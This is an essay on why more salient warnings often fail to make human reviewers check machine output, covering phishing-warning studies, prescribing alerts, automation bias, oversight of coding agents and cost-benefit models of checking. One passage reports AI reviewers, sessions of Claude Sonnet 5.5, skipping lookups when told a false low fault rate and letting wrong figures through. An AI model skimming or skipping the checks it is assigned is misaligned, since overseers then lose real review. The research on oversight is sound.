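# Why making people pay attention often fails to make them check

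## What checking means and how it is measured

Human review means that a person looks over a machine's work before it takes effect. For example, a doctor confirms a prescription that software has screened, a programmer approves code that an AI system wrote, or a computer user decides whether to go on to a website that the browser has flagged as fraudulent. Organisations count on these people to catch mistakes. When mistakes get through, the usual remedy is to try to get more of the reviewer's attention with a louder alert, a redesigned warning, a reminder or a training course, but these measures often change behaviour very little.

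*You've Been Warned* (Egelman, Cranor and Hong, 2008) describes an experiment in Pittsburgh, disguised as a shopping study, in which participants bought paper clips and cheap electronics online with their own credit cards. The researchers then sent them forged emails, apparently from Amazon and eBay, with a link to a fake login page. For one group, Internet Explorer 7 covered the whole screen with a warning that recommended closing the page. Two people in that group went ahead even though they believed the warning. One of them reasoned that it offered a way to continue, so "I figured it couldn't be that bad".

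This shopper had seen the warning and taken it in, so a larger one would hardly have helped. The shopper needed to make a check, which is an act that could reveal a fault in the thing under review. Comparing the web address with Amazon's real one would have been a check, as would leaving the page and logging in from the shop's own front page, which one participant in another group decided to do. Clicking "continue" or "approve" is not a check, because neither click can reveal a fault.

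### Notice, decide, find, act

A reviewer who catches a fault has done four things: noticed a signal, decided to check, found the fault, and acted on it. These steps condense a longer list in Cranor's *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop*, which she adapted from research on warnings. Her version separates noticing a message from staying with it long enough to read it, and adds understanding it, remembering it, wanting to comply, and being able to comply. She offers it as a checklist for designers and cautions that people skip and repeat steps. Wanting to comply matters most here. People may understand a message perfectly well, she writes, "yet decide not to bother complying with it". The influences she lists include whether they believe the message, whether they expect the recommended action to work, how long it will take, and how much they mind the delay to what they were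 doing.

"Signal" has a broad meaning here. It is often an alert or a red bar, but software also misses faults, and then the only signal is the work itself. Only a reviewer who decides to check without being prompted will catch these faults.

An attention intervention is meant to make the reviewer notice or remember something, without changing the time or effort a check takes or the consequences of skipping it. Most such interventions affect noticing by raising salience, which is how strongly a signal stands out from its surroundings. Training is harder to classify because a reminder that fraudulent websites exist affects noticing, while a lesson in how to read a web address affects finding.

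Some faults drop out at each step, so the share that reviewers catch is a product:

P(caught) = P(notice) × P(check, given notice) × P(find, given check) × P(act, given find)

Suppose reviewers notice 90% of signals, check 30% of those they notice, find the fault in 60% of checks, and act on 90% of findings. They would catch about 15% of faults. Making the signal impossible to miss would raise this to 16%, whereas doubling the rate of checking would raise it to 29%. Perfect noticing can multiply the catch rate by no more than 1/P(notice), which is a small gain when most people already notice and a large one when few do. A more salient warning could have helped a lot in a study by Egelman and colleagues, where six of ten people missed a small dialog box at least once because it appeared a few seconds late, while they were typing, and their keystrokes dismissed it.

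The formula is a simplification because the steps affect one another. For example, a warning that fills the screen may affect people's decision to check as well as their chance of noticing it, because its size suggests that the danger is serious.

A record of outcomes doesn't show where the chain broke. Some participants in the Pittsburgh experiment typed straight past the dialog box. Some saw a warning but took it for one of the routine messages they dismissed every day, a case of habituation, the weakening of a response to a repeated signal. The shopper quoted above believed the warning but thought the risk was small. Four others checked the web address and judged the forged one to be fine. The record would show only that all these people had carried on to a fraudulent site. It would also count two participants as having heeded the warning, although they had closed it without reading it,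 returned to the email and clicked the link again, repeating this four or five times before deciding that the websites were broken.

### Who reviews what

Four bodies of research bear on the question, and they differ in who the reviewer is and what the researchers could count.

With prescribing software, the reviewer is the doctor who enters the order. The software raises an alert when, say, a new drug clashes with another that the patient takes, and the doctor either removes the drug or overrides the alert and gives a reason. Hospitals can easily measure the override rate, the share of alerts that users dismiss, and it tends to be high. Checking means doing something such as opening a drug reference or the patient's record, which the override rate doesn't measure. Ordinary hospital data also seldom show how many prescriptions were wrong to begin with, so Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017),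 in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, built a simulator and planted the faults themselves. They asked 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe for nine fictional patients, and included in each patient's list one drug that the patient should never be given. A known fault planted to measure how many reviewers catch is called a seeded fault, and a fault that passes review is called an escaped fault. The simulator also logged when students opened the built-in drug reference and for how long.

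Research on automation bias developed in aviation and process control, where the reviewer is a pilot or an operator and checking means looking at the instruments or data behind the machine's advice. In the 1990s, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka defined automation bias as the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", meaning that people rely on the machine's output instead of looking for evidence themselves. This can lead to an omission error, which is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, or a commission error, which is following the machine when it is wrong. In the prescribing simulator, a student made an omission error by prescribing a harmful drug when the software gave no alert, and a commission error by withholding a safe drug because of a false alert.

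Neither count means much without a comparison group, because people also miss things when they have no aid. Lyell and colleagues' students missed the seeded fault in 49% of cases when they had no alerts. They missed it in 8% of cases with correct alerts, and in 78% with alerts that missed the real fault and flagged a harmless drug. Automation bias accounts for the 29 points between 49 and 78, and the rest of the misses would probably have happened anyway. *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?* also compared identical events with and without an aid, and attributed omission errors to the presence of the aid rather than a general tendency towards complacency. The aid modestly improved performance when it worked properly, which is one reason people keep relying on aids.

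In a 2010 review of the literature, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey treated automation bias and complacency as overlapping phenomena in which attention plays the central part. They were chiefly concerned with how people divide their attention between the machine's advice and other demands, and people can divide it poorly however loudly an alert sounds. They also concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias.

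With security warnings, the person who has to check is an ordinary computer user, who can read the web address, inspect the sender of an email or open the warning's technical details. Researchers usually measure the click-through rate, the share of warnings that users bypass to reach the page. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, gathered data on more than 25 million Chrome and Firefox warnings and found rates from about 10% to 70%, depending on the warning. The browsers also recorded clicks on links such as "Technical Details", which comes closer to observing a check. These data show what people do outside the lab, but not why they do it. Malkin and Egelman (2018), in *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings*, surveyed more than 6,000 people about real warnings as they met them. People had many reasons for obeying or ignoring a warning, which varied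 with context, and no single failure, including habituation, dominated.

The review of AI output is the newest of the four fields and the least measured. In this field, a check means reading the changed lines or running tests. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in the summer of 2025 about how they supervise coding agents, AI systems that plan and carry out programming work on their own. Twelve of the 17 worked at the same company as the researchers, and most of the tasks given to the agents were small. One developer read and approved every line. Others read the agent's plan and assumed that the agent had followed it, or skimmed its summary of the changes. Many took a passing test suite as proof that the code was right, although a test reveals only the faults it was written to find. One participant had shipped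 a feature in a programming language that was new to them a month earlier, and said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit". That developer noticed the changes and decided to check them, but may not have known the language well enough to find a fault.

Interviews of this kind don't measure the share of errors people catch. Controlled studies of AI oversight do produce numbers, often for overreliance, which means accepting machine advice that is wrong or worse than one's own judgement. Dhanorkar and colleagues object that these studies mostly use artificial verification tasks and proxy measures.

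### Why a click is a poor measure

Override and click-through rates are popular because computers log them automatically. But they are flawed measures of checking, because someone who checks carefully should still dismiss false alarms and approve sound work.

Two doctors can have the same override rate, the share of alerts they dismiss, even if only one of them checks the alerts. Suppose that prescribing software raises 100 alerts and 10 of them point to a real problem, which gives the alerts a predictive value of 10%. One doctor looks into every alert, follows the 10 real ones and dismisses the other 90. Another follows 10 alerts at random and dismisses the rest without looking at them. Both have an override rate of 90%, but the second doctor misses nine of the 10 real problems on average.

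Akhawe and Felt ran into the same difficulty when they asked what the ideal click-through rate would be. For warnings about malicious software and fraudulent websites, the rate should be close to zero because almost all of these warnings are correct. The ideal rate is less clear for warnings about a site's security certificate, because a badly configured but harmless server can set them off. On one view, users should learn to recognise these false alarms and click through all of them; on another, they should stop every time, which would push website owners to fix their certificates. A 50% click-through rate could therefore be a poor result or a fair one, depending on the warning and on the view one takes. Akhawe and Felt also point out that each click may come from someone who never read the warning or from someone who made an informed decision that it was mistaken.

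Counting checks directly is better, but still inconclusive. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019), a later analysis of the prescribing experiment, used the logs of the drug reference. When the software was wrong, students who did not open the relevant page missed the fault more often, but 46% missed it despite having opened the page that described it. The paper likens this to "looking-but-not-seeing" and concludes that verification is a matter of degree. Students who missed faults spent 24.7% of their time in the reference, against 28.4% for those who did not. The gap is modest, and because reading time was not assigned, the more careful readers may have been more capable prescribers to begin with. When the alerts were correct, opening the reference made no detectable difference to whether a student caught the fault. Because skipping a check does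 no harm when the software is right, people can easily learn to skip checks.

The share of seeded faults that reviewers catch comes closest to measuring what organisations want, since the researcher knows how many faults there were. But the test conditions can be unrealistic. In Lyell and colleagues' experiment, every patient had a serious prescribing fault, a far higher rate than any doctor would expect to meet, and the students were working for two movie vouchers with nobody's health at stake. Results from seeded faults are therefore most useful alongside records of real work, where the conditions are real but the number of faults is unknown.

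### Salience, or costs and consequences?

One explanation for failed review is that checking depends on salience. Reviewers would check if they noticed the signal, but it is too faint or too frequent, so the remedy is better design. The other explanation is that reviewers mostly do notice the signal, and whether they check depends on their circumstances. These include how long a check takes, what other work is waiting, whether they gain anything by catching a fault, and whether they are accountable, meaning that they will have to justify their conduct to someone who can reward or sanction them.

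Both accounts have supporting evidence. In the Pittsburgh experiment, the small dialog box had no measurable benefit, while the warnings that interrupted people helped a great deal, which supports the salience account. The shopper who believed a full-screen warning and carried on anyway fits the second account. Some failures fit neither, such as the four people who examined a forged address and found it convincing. They needed knowledge that neither a more prominent warning nor a stronger incentive would have given them at that moment.

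The two accounts make different predictions. If salience determines whether people check, a more prominent signal should lead to more checks and fewer escaped faults while pay, deadlines and supervision stay the same. If costs and consequences determine it, changing those should change the catch rate even when the signal stays the same. Many experiments lack the comparison needed to test this. Lyell and colleagues told all their students that the alerts had occasionally been wrong and that they should "always double check" against the drug reference. This was purely an attention intervention, and the students still missed most of the seeded faults when the alerts were faulty. But because every student received the instruction, we don't know how many more they would have missed without it.

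## When a reviewer decides that checking is not worth the effort

A check takes time, and when most of the work is sound, most checks find nothing. Several researchers have treated the choice to check as a trade-off between that time and the harm a missed fault would do. Their models show how often reviewers would still fail to check even if they noticed every signal and reasoned perfectly, but don't describe how reviewers actually think.

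### Accepting an answer or working it out

The simplest model gives the reviewer two options. An AI system offers an answer, along with an accurate figure for how likely the answer is to be right. The reviewer either accepts it or ignores it and solves the problem alone. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, set out this model, and Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, use it to explain overreliance. In their version, a person accepts the AI's answer when

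P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β)

P_AI is the probability that the AI's answer is right, and P_H is the probability that the person would be right working alone. The person receives a reward γ (gamma) for a correct final answer and a penalty β (beta) for a wrong one. Solving the problem takes λ (lambda) in time or mental effort.

On average, accepting is worth P_AI·γ − (1 − P_AI)·β, and solving is worth P_H·γ − (1 − P_H)·β − λ, because the person spends the effort λ whether or not the answer is right. Accepting is the better choice when it is worth at least as much as solving, which rearranges to the formula above.

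If solving a problem took no effort, the person would accept the AI's answer only when the AI was at least as likely to be right as they were. Effort lowers that threshold. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a person who never makes mistakes. A right answer earns one unit, a wrong answer loses one, and the effort of solving the problem counts as a loss of half a unit. The threshold is then 1 − 0.5/2, or 75%. This person will accept an answer that has a one in four chance of being wrong, although they know that chance, know they would have got it right themselves, and have overlooked nothing. With a reward and penalty of ten units each, the threshold would rise to 97.5%.

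Whether skipping the check counts as a failure depends on who bears the effort of checking and the harm from errors. Bansal and colleagues treat λ as a loss to the whole team, so the person is right to save the effort, and they propose training AI systems to be most dependable on the answers people will accept. Holstein and colleagues call the same behaviour a misalignment of incentives, which fits better when a wrong answer harms the organisation much more than the reviewer. They propose a bonus for correct answers that people reach on their own, which cancels the bias when it equals λ/P_H. A targeted version slightly improved accuracy in their experiment.

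Solving the whole problem again takes more work than most checks. Most reviewers can do something smaller, such as reading part of the code or looking up one figure, so they also have to decide how much to check.

### How long to keep looking

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, answers this with search theory, which B. O. Koopman developed for the US Navy in the 1940s. The reviewer is searching for a fault that may or may not be there. If there is one, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

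1 − e^(−V/κ)

where κ (kappa) is the average time it takes to find a fault that is present. If κ is five minutes, a reviewer finds 63% of faults in five minutes, 86% in ten and 95% in fifteen. Each extra minute finds less than the one before.

Let q be the share of items that contain a fault. Repairing a fault during review takes R minutes, and a fault that escapes costs somebody c minutes later on, so finding one saves c − R minutes. The first minute of checking therefore saves about q(c − R)/κ minutes on average. If that is less than one minute, checking isn't worth starting. This gives a threshold for the fault rate:

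q† = κ/(c − R)

Below q†, the best checking time is zero. Above it, the reviewer should continue until another minute of checking would save only a minute, which happens after

V* = κ·ln(q/q†)

Lijo uses κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, so an escaped fault takes ten hours to fix. The threshold is 5/590, or about 0.85%. If the machine's work is faulty less often than that, checking takes more time than it saves. If 10% of items are faulty, the reviewer should check each one for about 12 minutes. This finds roughly 92% of the faults and leaves an escaped fault in 0.85% of items.

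That last figure equals the threshold, as it will whenever the reviewer checks at all. If the machine's fault rate were 1%, the reviewer would spend less than a minute checking each item, and 0.85% of items would still carry an escaped fault. A better machine therefore reduces checking time but not the share of items with escaped faults, until its fault rate falls below the threshold and the reviewer stops checking altogether. Making faults easier to find does reduce that share. If the average search took one minute instead of five, a reviewer facing a 10% fault rate would check for about four minutes and let through only 0.17%.

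### Who pays for an escaped fault

The calculation includes all 600 minutes, no matter who loses them. In practice, a reviewer may approve a faulty report and never hear about it again, while a customer or colleague loses those 600 minutes.

Suppose the reviewer personally loses only 60 of the 600 minutes. The reviewer's threshold is then 5/(60 − 10), or 10%. At a fault rate of 10%, not checking is the best choice for the reviewer, and every fault escapes. The reviewer loses an average of six minutes per item by skipping the check, whereas the 12-minute check would take about 14 minutes of their time once repairs and the remaining escaped faults are included. Counting everyone's time, however, each unchecked item takes 60 minutes, and each checked item would have taken 18.

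*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) applies the same reasoning to programmers who review code written by AI. When the consequence of a missed fault feels remote, skimming "becomes the rational response even for someone who intends to be careful".

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) gives a more general model of the split between a worker's interests and the institution's. The two attach different values to success and failure. The worker can do a task by hand, give it to an AI system and check the result, or give it to the AI and not check. Huang and colleagues prove that access to AI can make some workers less valuable to the institution, even though every worker chooses sensibly and has no psychological bias. The workers at risk are those who are poor at finding the AI's mistakes, because they gain little from checking.

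In this model, a worker who becomes slightly less efficient at a task may also switch abruptly from doing all of it by hand to accepting all of the AI's output unchecked. A more capable AI can make this happen to more workers, because poor checkers become more inclined to delegate work they would have done better themselves.

Huang and colleagues apply the model to one clinician's diagnoses of 38 patients to show how it could use real records. Working alone, the clinician matched the experts on all 14 conditions in 44.7% of cases, and the AI system alone did so in 36.8%. With the AI, the clinician matched them in 39.5% of cases and took about a third less time. Under the model's assumptions, these figures imply that the clinician detected only about 9% of the AI's errors. Data on one person can't confirm the theory, and the researchers offer them as an illustration.

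An organisation might try to close the gap by paying reviewers for accuracy. Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that this becomes more expensive as the machine improves. If pay rises linearly with accuracy, the amount needed to keep a reviewer working grows at least in proportion to 1/q. In Lijo's model, ignoring repair time, a reviewer who receives a bonus for every correct item will start checking only if the bonus is worth more than κ/q minutes of their time. If κ is five minutes, the bonus must exceed 50 minutes' pay per item at a fault rate of 10%, and 500 minutes' pay at 1%. More elaborate schemes may slow this growth, but Yin and colleagues show that no scheme based only on accuracy can stop it.

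Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* reports earlier work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who named this problem the human-AI contracting paradox. A reliable system's output is nearly always correct, so reviewers who are paid for accuracy have little reason to put effort into checking it.

To make checking worthwhile, Yin and colleagues propose planting faults and paying reviewers a bonus for each one they correct. The reward for checking then depends on how many faults the organisation plants and how much it pays for them, however rare the machine's own mistakes become. But reviewers might learn to tell planted faults from real ones, which the researchers raise as an important practical question.

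### When the reviewer misjudges the fault rate

A reviewer who bears the full cost of escaped faults may still check too little because they think the machine is better than it is. If 10% of items are faulty but the reviewer believes only 1% are, the formula gives less than a minute of checking, and about 8.5% of items go out with a fault.

The table compares this reviewer with the two described above. The true fault rate is 10% in every row, and the last column gives the total cost of checking, repairs and later damage, no matter who pays.

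| Reviewer | Checking time per item | Items with an escaped fault | Total cost per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bears all 600 minutes and knows the fault rate | 12 minutes | 0.85% | 18 minutes |
| Bears 60 of the 600 minutes and knows the fault rate | 0 minutes | 10% | 60 minutes |
| Bears all 600 minutes but believes the rate is 1% | 0.8 minutes | 8.5% | 52 minutes |

A manager who timed the work would think the reviewer in the last row was doing well, because they finish each item about 12 minutes sooner than the reviewer in the first row. The opposite mistake does less damage. A reviewer who believes the fault rate is ten times higher than it is checks for too long, but the net loss is only about seven minutes per item.

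Reviewers can't easily find out the true fault rate themselves. To show with 95% confidence that it is below 0.85%, a reviewer would have to audit 352 items and find no faults.

Lijo tested the effect of a false belief on AI reviewers, each a separate session of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each reviewer received a short financial brief with nine figures taken from company filings. The brief had either no fault or one figure that had been deliberately made wrong. The reviewer could look up lines of the original statements one at a time, and nine lookups were enough to check the whole brief. The instructions put the time for a lookup at three minutes and the time lost to a missed fault at ten hours, so checking the whole brief saves time on average when more than 4.5% of briefs are faulty.

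In one part of the experiment, 30% of the briefs were faulty. When Lijo told the reviewer the true rate, it looked figures up in all 40 reviews and no faults escaped. When he said the rate was 3%, it looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. The false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but caused an expected 135 minutes of damage. The reviewer could recognise a fault when it looked in the right place, since it corrected the wrong figure in every review where it opened a line that exposed it.

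In a third group of reviews, the model received the false 3% figure with an instruction to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified. This instruction resembles the reminders that organisations give people, and it helped little. In 26 of the 40 reviews, the model called the figure unverified and then checked nothing. The fault still escaped in 17.5% of briefs.

The experiment clearly shows that a false fault rate can suppress checking, but it is weak evidence about human reviewers. The costs were written into the model's instructions, and the model often did the arithmetic explicitly. Its behaviour also did not follow the search formula, which predicts that checking increases gradually as faults become more common. When Lijo gave the true rate each time, the model made either no lookups or all nine in 96% of reviews, although even a single lookup caught about a third of the seeded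 faults.

### Where salience could come in

None of these formulas contains a term for salience. How long a reviewer checks depends on the fault rate they expect, how long faults take to find, and what repairs and escaped faults cost them. A more prominent alert can change the decision only by changing one of these factors.

An alert might change how likely the reviewer thinks a fault is. Suppose that 1% of ordinary items are faulty, compared with 10% of items that trigger an alert. The alert then gives the reviewer a good reason to spend 12 minutes on an item instead of less than one. That reason depends on the alert's accuracy, so a red alert is no more informative than a grey one if both are right 10% of the time. A reviewer may at first take red as a sign of greater danger and check for longer, but if red alerts are wrong just as often, that effect should wear off in anyone who learns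 from experience.

Prominence can also reduce the effort of a check. Highlighting the exact line that is likely to be wrong, for example, shortens the search. A message can also change how serious an escaped fault seems. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites research in which people engaged more with an AI system's output when the consequences of an error became more salient to them. In the model, this would count as a change in the reviewer's estimate of c. The caution in Lijo's experiment did none of these things very effectively. It gave reviewers reason to doubt the 3% figure but no other figure to use, which may be why most reviews went on as if 3% were true.

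The models describe what a reviewer does after noticing the signal, so they are not an argument against making a signal more visible when people are missing it, as happened with the dialog box in the Pittsburgh experiment.

### Herley's case for ignoring security advice

Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research applied this kind of reasoning to ordinary computer users long before the recent work on AI. In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009), he argued that people who ignored security advice were behaving rationally, although security experts often described them as lazy or ignorant. Everyone who follows a piece of advice spends effort on it every day, but it benefits only the few who would otherwise have become victims.

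If an attack catches 1% of users each year and each victim spends ten hours clearing up, the average loss is six minutes per user per year. Advice that completely prevented the attack would be worth following only if it took less than 0.98 seconds a day. For phishing, the use of forged emails and websites to steal passwords, Herley used an estimate that 0.37% of users fell victim each year, which lowers the limit to 0.36 seconds a day. A user who inspected web addresses for one minute a day would lose 365 minutes a year to avoid an expected loss of 2.22 minutes.

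The money lost to phishing does little to make checking worth a user's effort. Herley estimated phishing losses in the United States at $60 million a year, or 33 cents per internet user, and banks generally refunded their customers. Preventing phishing thus took effort from users, even though much of the harm fell on the banks.

He was especially critical of warnings about website certificates, which browsers use to confirm a site's identity. As far as he could tell, practically all of them were false alarms, because criminals preferred going without a certificate to risking a warning. He knew of no evidence that one had ever saved a user from harm. Experts justified the warnings by the worst case, but users had learned from what usually happened.

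Herley thought much security advice was beneficial if one ignores the effort of following it. He acknowledged that data on attacks were scarce, and he added a note that the paper should not encourage anyone to ignore security policies. His argument is somewhat circular, however. He infers from users' rejection of the advice that they judged it to be too much effort, which assumes that they weighed the effort against the benefit.

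Herley's figures also concern routine vigilance, when nothing in particular seems wrong. Checking is far more worthwhile after an accurate warning, and Akhawe and Felt noted that browser warnings about malicious and fraudulent sites are almost always correct. If ignoring one is likely to waste ten hours, it makes sense to spend a minute checking the address. Herley's argument therefore does little to justify the Pittsburgh shopper who believed such a warning and went ahead anyway.

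### Do people decide this way?

*Dancing Pigs or Externalities?* (Redmiles, Mazurek and Dickerson, 2018) tested the rational account with real money. The study gave 150 online workers accounts on a simulated bank website, each holding up to $5 that the worker could keep. A program "hacked" accounts at random and emptied them. Workers could turn on two-factor authentication, a second login step using a code sent by text message. Each worker was told the chance of being hacked, which was 1%, 20% or 50%, and how much protection two-factor authentication gave. Two-factor authentication is a precaution rather than a check, but it poses the same choice between a small, certain effort and an uncertain loss.

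The researchers valued the workers' time at their estimated wage and worked out which choice was better in each case. In the first round, 48% of the workers chose correctly, about the same as chance. In a second round with newly assigned risks, 58% did. In that round, 75% of those facing the highest risk chose correctly, compared with 46% of those facing the lowest, for whom the mistake was turning on protection that took more time than it was worth, so carelessness alone does not explain the errors.

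People did respond to costs and risks. In the first round, those who learned of a higher risk were more likely to turn on the protection, and people who had been slow to log in the first time were less likely to use it the second time. But a worker's first choice was the best single predictor of the second, explaining about 35% of the variation, even though the risk had usually changed. Redmiles and colleagues describe this as anchoring, a tendency to stick with an initial decision. If reviewers behave the same way, some will keep checking when it is no longer worth the effort, and others will keep skipping checks after the stakes have risen.

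Field results can also have more than one explanation. Lijo discusses an experiment in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants a business problem chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% of them got the right answer. Those who had GPT-4 and a short introduction to using it took 26.2 minutes on average, and only 60% were right. They may have trusted the system too much, or they may have seen little reason to check carefully when no client would suffer from a mistake. As Lijo points out, the published data can't separate these explanations, but an experiment that varied the stakes or told people the system's error rate could.

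The exact numbers in the search model depend on its detection curve, which assumes that a reviewer who keeps looking will eventually find any fault. Lyell and colleagues' prescribing experiment gives a reason to doubt this assumption, since many students opened the page that described the problem and still missed it. More time on the page might not have helped them much. When Lijo replaced the curve with two others, the best checking time no longer followed the logarithm of the fault rate, and the share of escaped faults no longer stayed constant. Under any detection curve, though, a reviewer who weighs the effort of checking against its benefit never checks longer because they believe the machine makes fewer mistakes.

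## What happens when warnings are made harder to miss

People tend to pay less attention to a warning they see every day, though they will probably notice one they see once a year. If this loss of attention is what stops them from checking, making warnings harder to miss should get them to check again.

### How attention to a warning fades

People habituate involuntarily. On the standard account, the brain forms a model of something when it first appears, compares later appearances with that model, and responds more weakly when they match. The response partly recovers after a break, and it recovers when the thing looks different.

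Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, measured how people responded to repeated security warnings over a working week. Each of the fifteen participants lay in a brain scanner at the same time every day while a camera tracked their eyes. They saw each of 40 security warnings four times a day, mixed with pictures of ordinary software, and rated how serious each warning was. Half of the warnings always looked the same, while the other half changed from one showing to the next by gaining a warning symbol or a red background, or by jiggling or growing as they appeared.

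Each time a warning was repeated, activity fell in the brain regions that process images, and so did the number of fixations, the points where people's eyes came to rest. Over a warning's four showings in a day, the number fell by roughly three-quarters of a fixation, and about half of that drop was recovered by the next day. The average fell from 9.1 fixations on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. Attention declined more slowly for the warnings that changed, but it recovered no better overnight.

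These participants had nothing to decide, and they saw far more warnings than people normally do. So Vance and colleagues ran a second experiment, in which 102 students used their own Android phones for 15 weekdays. Each day the students installed and ranked three little-known apps from an app store that the researchers secretly ran. Before each download, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had seeded more than a third of these lists with something alarming, such as permission to sell the user's browsing data or charge purchases to their credit card. Students could catch these permissions by reading the list. They had passed a quiz on which permissions to refuse, and their instructions warned that they could lose their course credit if they reviewed too many dangerous apps.

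At the start, students rejected 87% of the dangerous apps. After three weeks, those whose warning always looked the same rejected 55%, while those whose warning kept changing rejected 76%. The odds that a student would reject a dangerous app were also about twice as high after at least a day without warnings.

This is strong evidence that salience matters. Both groups faced the same task and the same threat to their course credit, and each student saw a randomly assigned warning, so the 21-point difference must come from how the warnings looked. Changing their appearance prevented about two-thirds of the decline.

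Even though the students saw fewer than five warnings a day, those with changing warnings were still installing about a quarter of the dangerous apps by the end. Some of them may have learned that nothing bad happened when they did, since the apps were in fact safe. But the students still cared about the permissions, and in a survey at the end they rated their concern about the dangerous ones at 6 out of 7 on average. The analysis covers only dangerous apps, so it doesn't show whether students with changing warnings read the lists more carefully or simply rejected more apps of every kind.

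### Yellow letters, swiping and typing

In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013) tested a wider range of designs, which they called attractors because each was meant to draw the user's eye to the one line in a dialog box that mattered. One attractor put the line in yellow letters on black, following American guidelines for warning signs. Others blocked the risky button until the user had waited for an animation to finish, swiped the mouse across the line, or typed it out. Users could always cancel immediately.

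In one experiment, about 2,300 online workers thought they were reviewing games. A game's website appeared to need a Microsoft plug-in, and a forged Windows dialog asked whether to install it. Some people saw "Microsoft Corporation" as the publisher and others saw "Miicr0s0ft Corporation". With a plain dialog, the misspelling made almost no difference to how many people installed the plug-in.

In another experiment, researchers tested the effect of repetition by asking 878 people to answer the same dialog box as many times as they could in five minutes. At first, the highlighted line showed only how many boxes they had dismissed. Later it changed to an instruction to press "No" and finish early. The table gives results from both experiments for five of the designs.

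| Design | Installed software from "Microsoft" | Installed software from "Miicr0s0ft" | Followed the new instruction the first time it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain dialog | 63% | 61% | 14% |
| Yellow letters on black | 65% | 39% | 15% |
| Animation with a wait | 60% | 31% | 59% |
| Swipe across the line | 56% | 36% | 58% |
| Type out the line | 60% | 32% | 74% |

Yellow letters worked nearly as well as the blocking designs for people who saw them once, but no better than plain text after many repetitions. The number of repetitions does not explain this result. People could click through the plain and yellow dialogs faster and so saw more of them, but when the researchers cut the repetitions to 22, about the number that people with the blocking designs saw, at most 20% responded to the new instruction.

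*Harder to Ignore?* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2014), a follow-up, added groups who saw few repetitions, which made it possible to measure how much of its effect each design lost with repetition. Without an attractor, heavy repetition cut the share of people who responded to the change to a third of its earlier level. Some attractors also lost part of their effect, but the two that forced people to interact with the changed text did not. In the earlier experiments, the designs of this kind were swiping and typing.

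### Why the forced steps lasted

Requiring people to type a publisher's name before they can install the software forces them to read the name without making it more conspicuous. Reviewers normally save time by skipping a check, but people who have to type the name spend that time anyway. The forced steps therefore reduced the time people could save by ignoring the text, so they don't meet the definition of an attention intervention.

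An added step can change behaviour because people read the text and act on it, or because the nuisance puts them off regardless of the text's content. Typing lowered installations from the publisher "Miicr0s0ft" by 29 points but from "Microsoft" by only about four, so most of its effect must have come from the information in the line.

Lengthening the wait had a different result in a third experiment, in which a game asked for permission to access files on the user's computer. When Bravo-Lillo and colleagues raised the wait from five seconds to ten, people granted fewer dangerous requests, but the share of harmless requests they granted fell just as much. The groups were small, with fewer than 40 people each, but the longer wait seems to have discouraged people from granting requests without helping them tell which were dangerous. The researchers also acknowledge that annoyance may have inflated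 the results of the repetition experiment, because people who disliked the blocking designs had more reason to try the "No" button.

Some people read the line and still installed the software. Of the 31 people who installed it after typing out "Miicr0s0ft", 23 could later pick that name from a list. In pilot tests, people who had noticed a misspelling but installed the software anyway often said they felt safe because they had antivirus software. Like the Pittsburgh shopper, they had noticed the signal but thought the risk was small.

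The forced steps also took time when nothing was wrong, and typing was the slowest. People needed 37 seconds to complete their first swipe. Practice brought this below five seconds, but swiping still added three or four seconds to every dialog.

### What Chrome's redesign changed

In the browser data from 2013, Akhawe and Felt found that users clicked through 70.2% of Chrome's warnings about security certificates and 33.0% of Firefox's, a gap of 37 points. The rate for Firefox's warnings about malicious software was only 7.2%. They concluded that a warning's design could have an enormous effect. The comparison between certificate warnings is fairer because these warnings are often false alarms, so they differ from malicious software warnings in accuracy as well as design.

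Part of that gap came from the browsers' rules for trusting sites, not from how the warnings looked. Firefox could remember that a user had chosen to trust a site, whereas Chrome asked again on every visit. Suppose someone turns back from one site and visits another nine times despite the warning. The same behavior would count as one click-through in two warnings (50%) in Firefox, but nine in ten (90%) in Chrome. Chrome also didn't let users bypass warnings on some important sites, such as PayPal, where people might have been more careful. Akhawe and Felt estimated that this could explain up to 15 of the 37 points.

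In *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning* (2014), Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues showed some Chrome users a copy of Firefox's warning to isolate the effect of design. The share of users who clicked through fell from 67.9% to 56.1%. After allowing for an extra pop-up in the real Firefox, the researchers attributed between a third and a half of the gap between the two browsers' click-through rates to design.

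They also tested several ways of making the warnings more striking, with very little effect. Adding a picture of a policeman to Chrome's warning left the rate at 68.9%, and a picture of a criminal lowered it only to 66.5%. Neither removing the human figure from the Firefox copy nor restyling its colours and buttons made a difference.

Google then redesigned Chrome's certificate warning. The new version replaced technical language about certificates with the heading "Your connection is not private" and a short sentence about attackers who might steal passwords, messages or credit card details. The buttons for leaving and for going ahead had been equally prominent, but now the button for leaving was bright blue and the option to go ahead was a grey text link that appeared only after the user clicked "Advanced".

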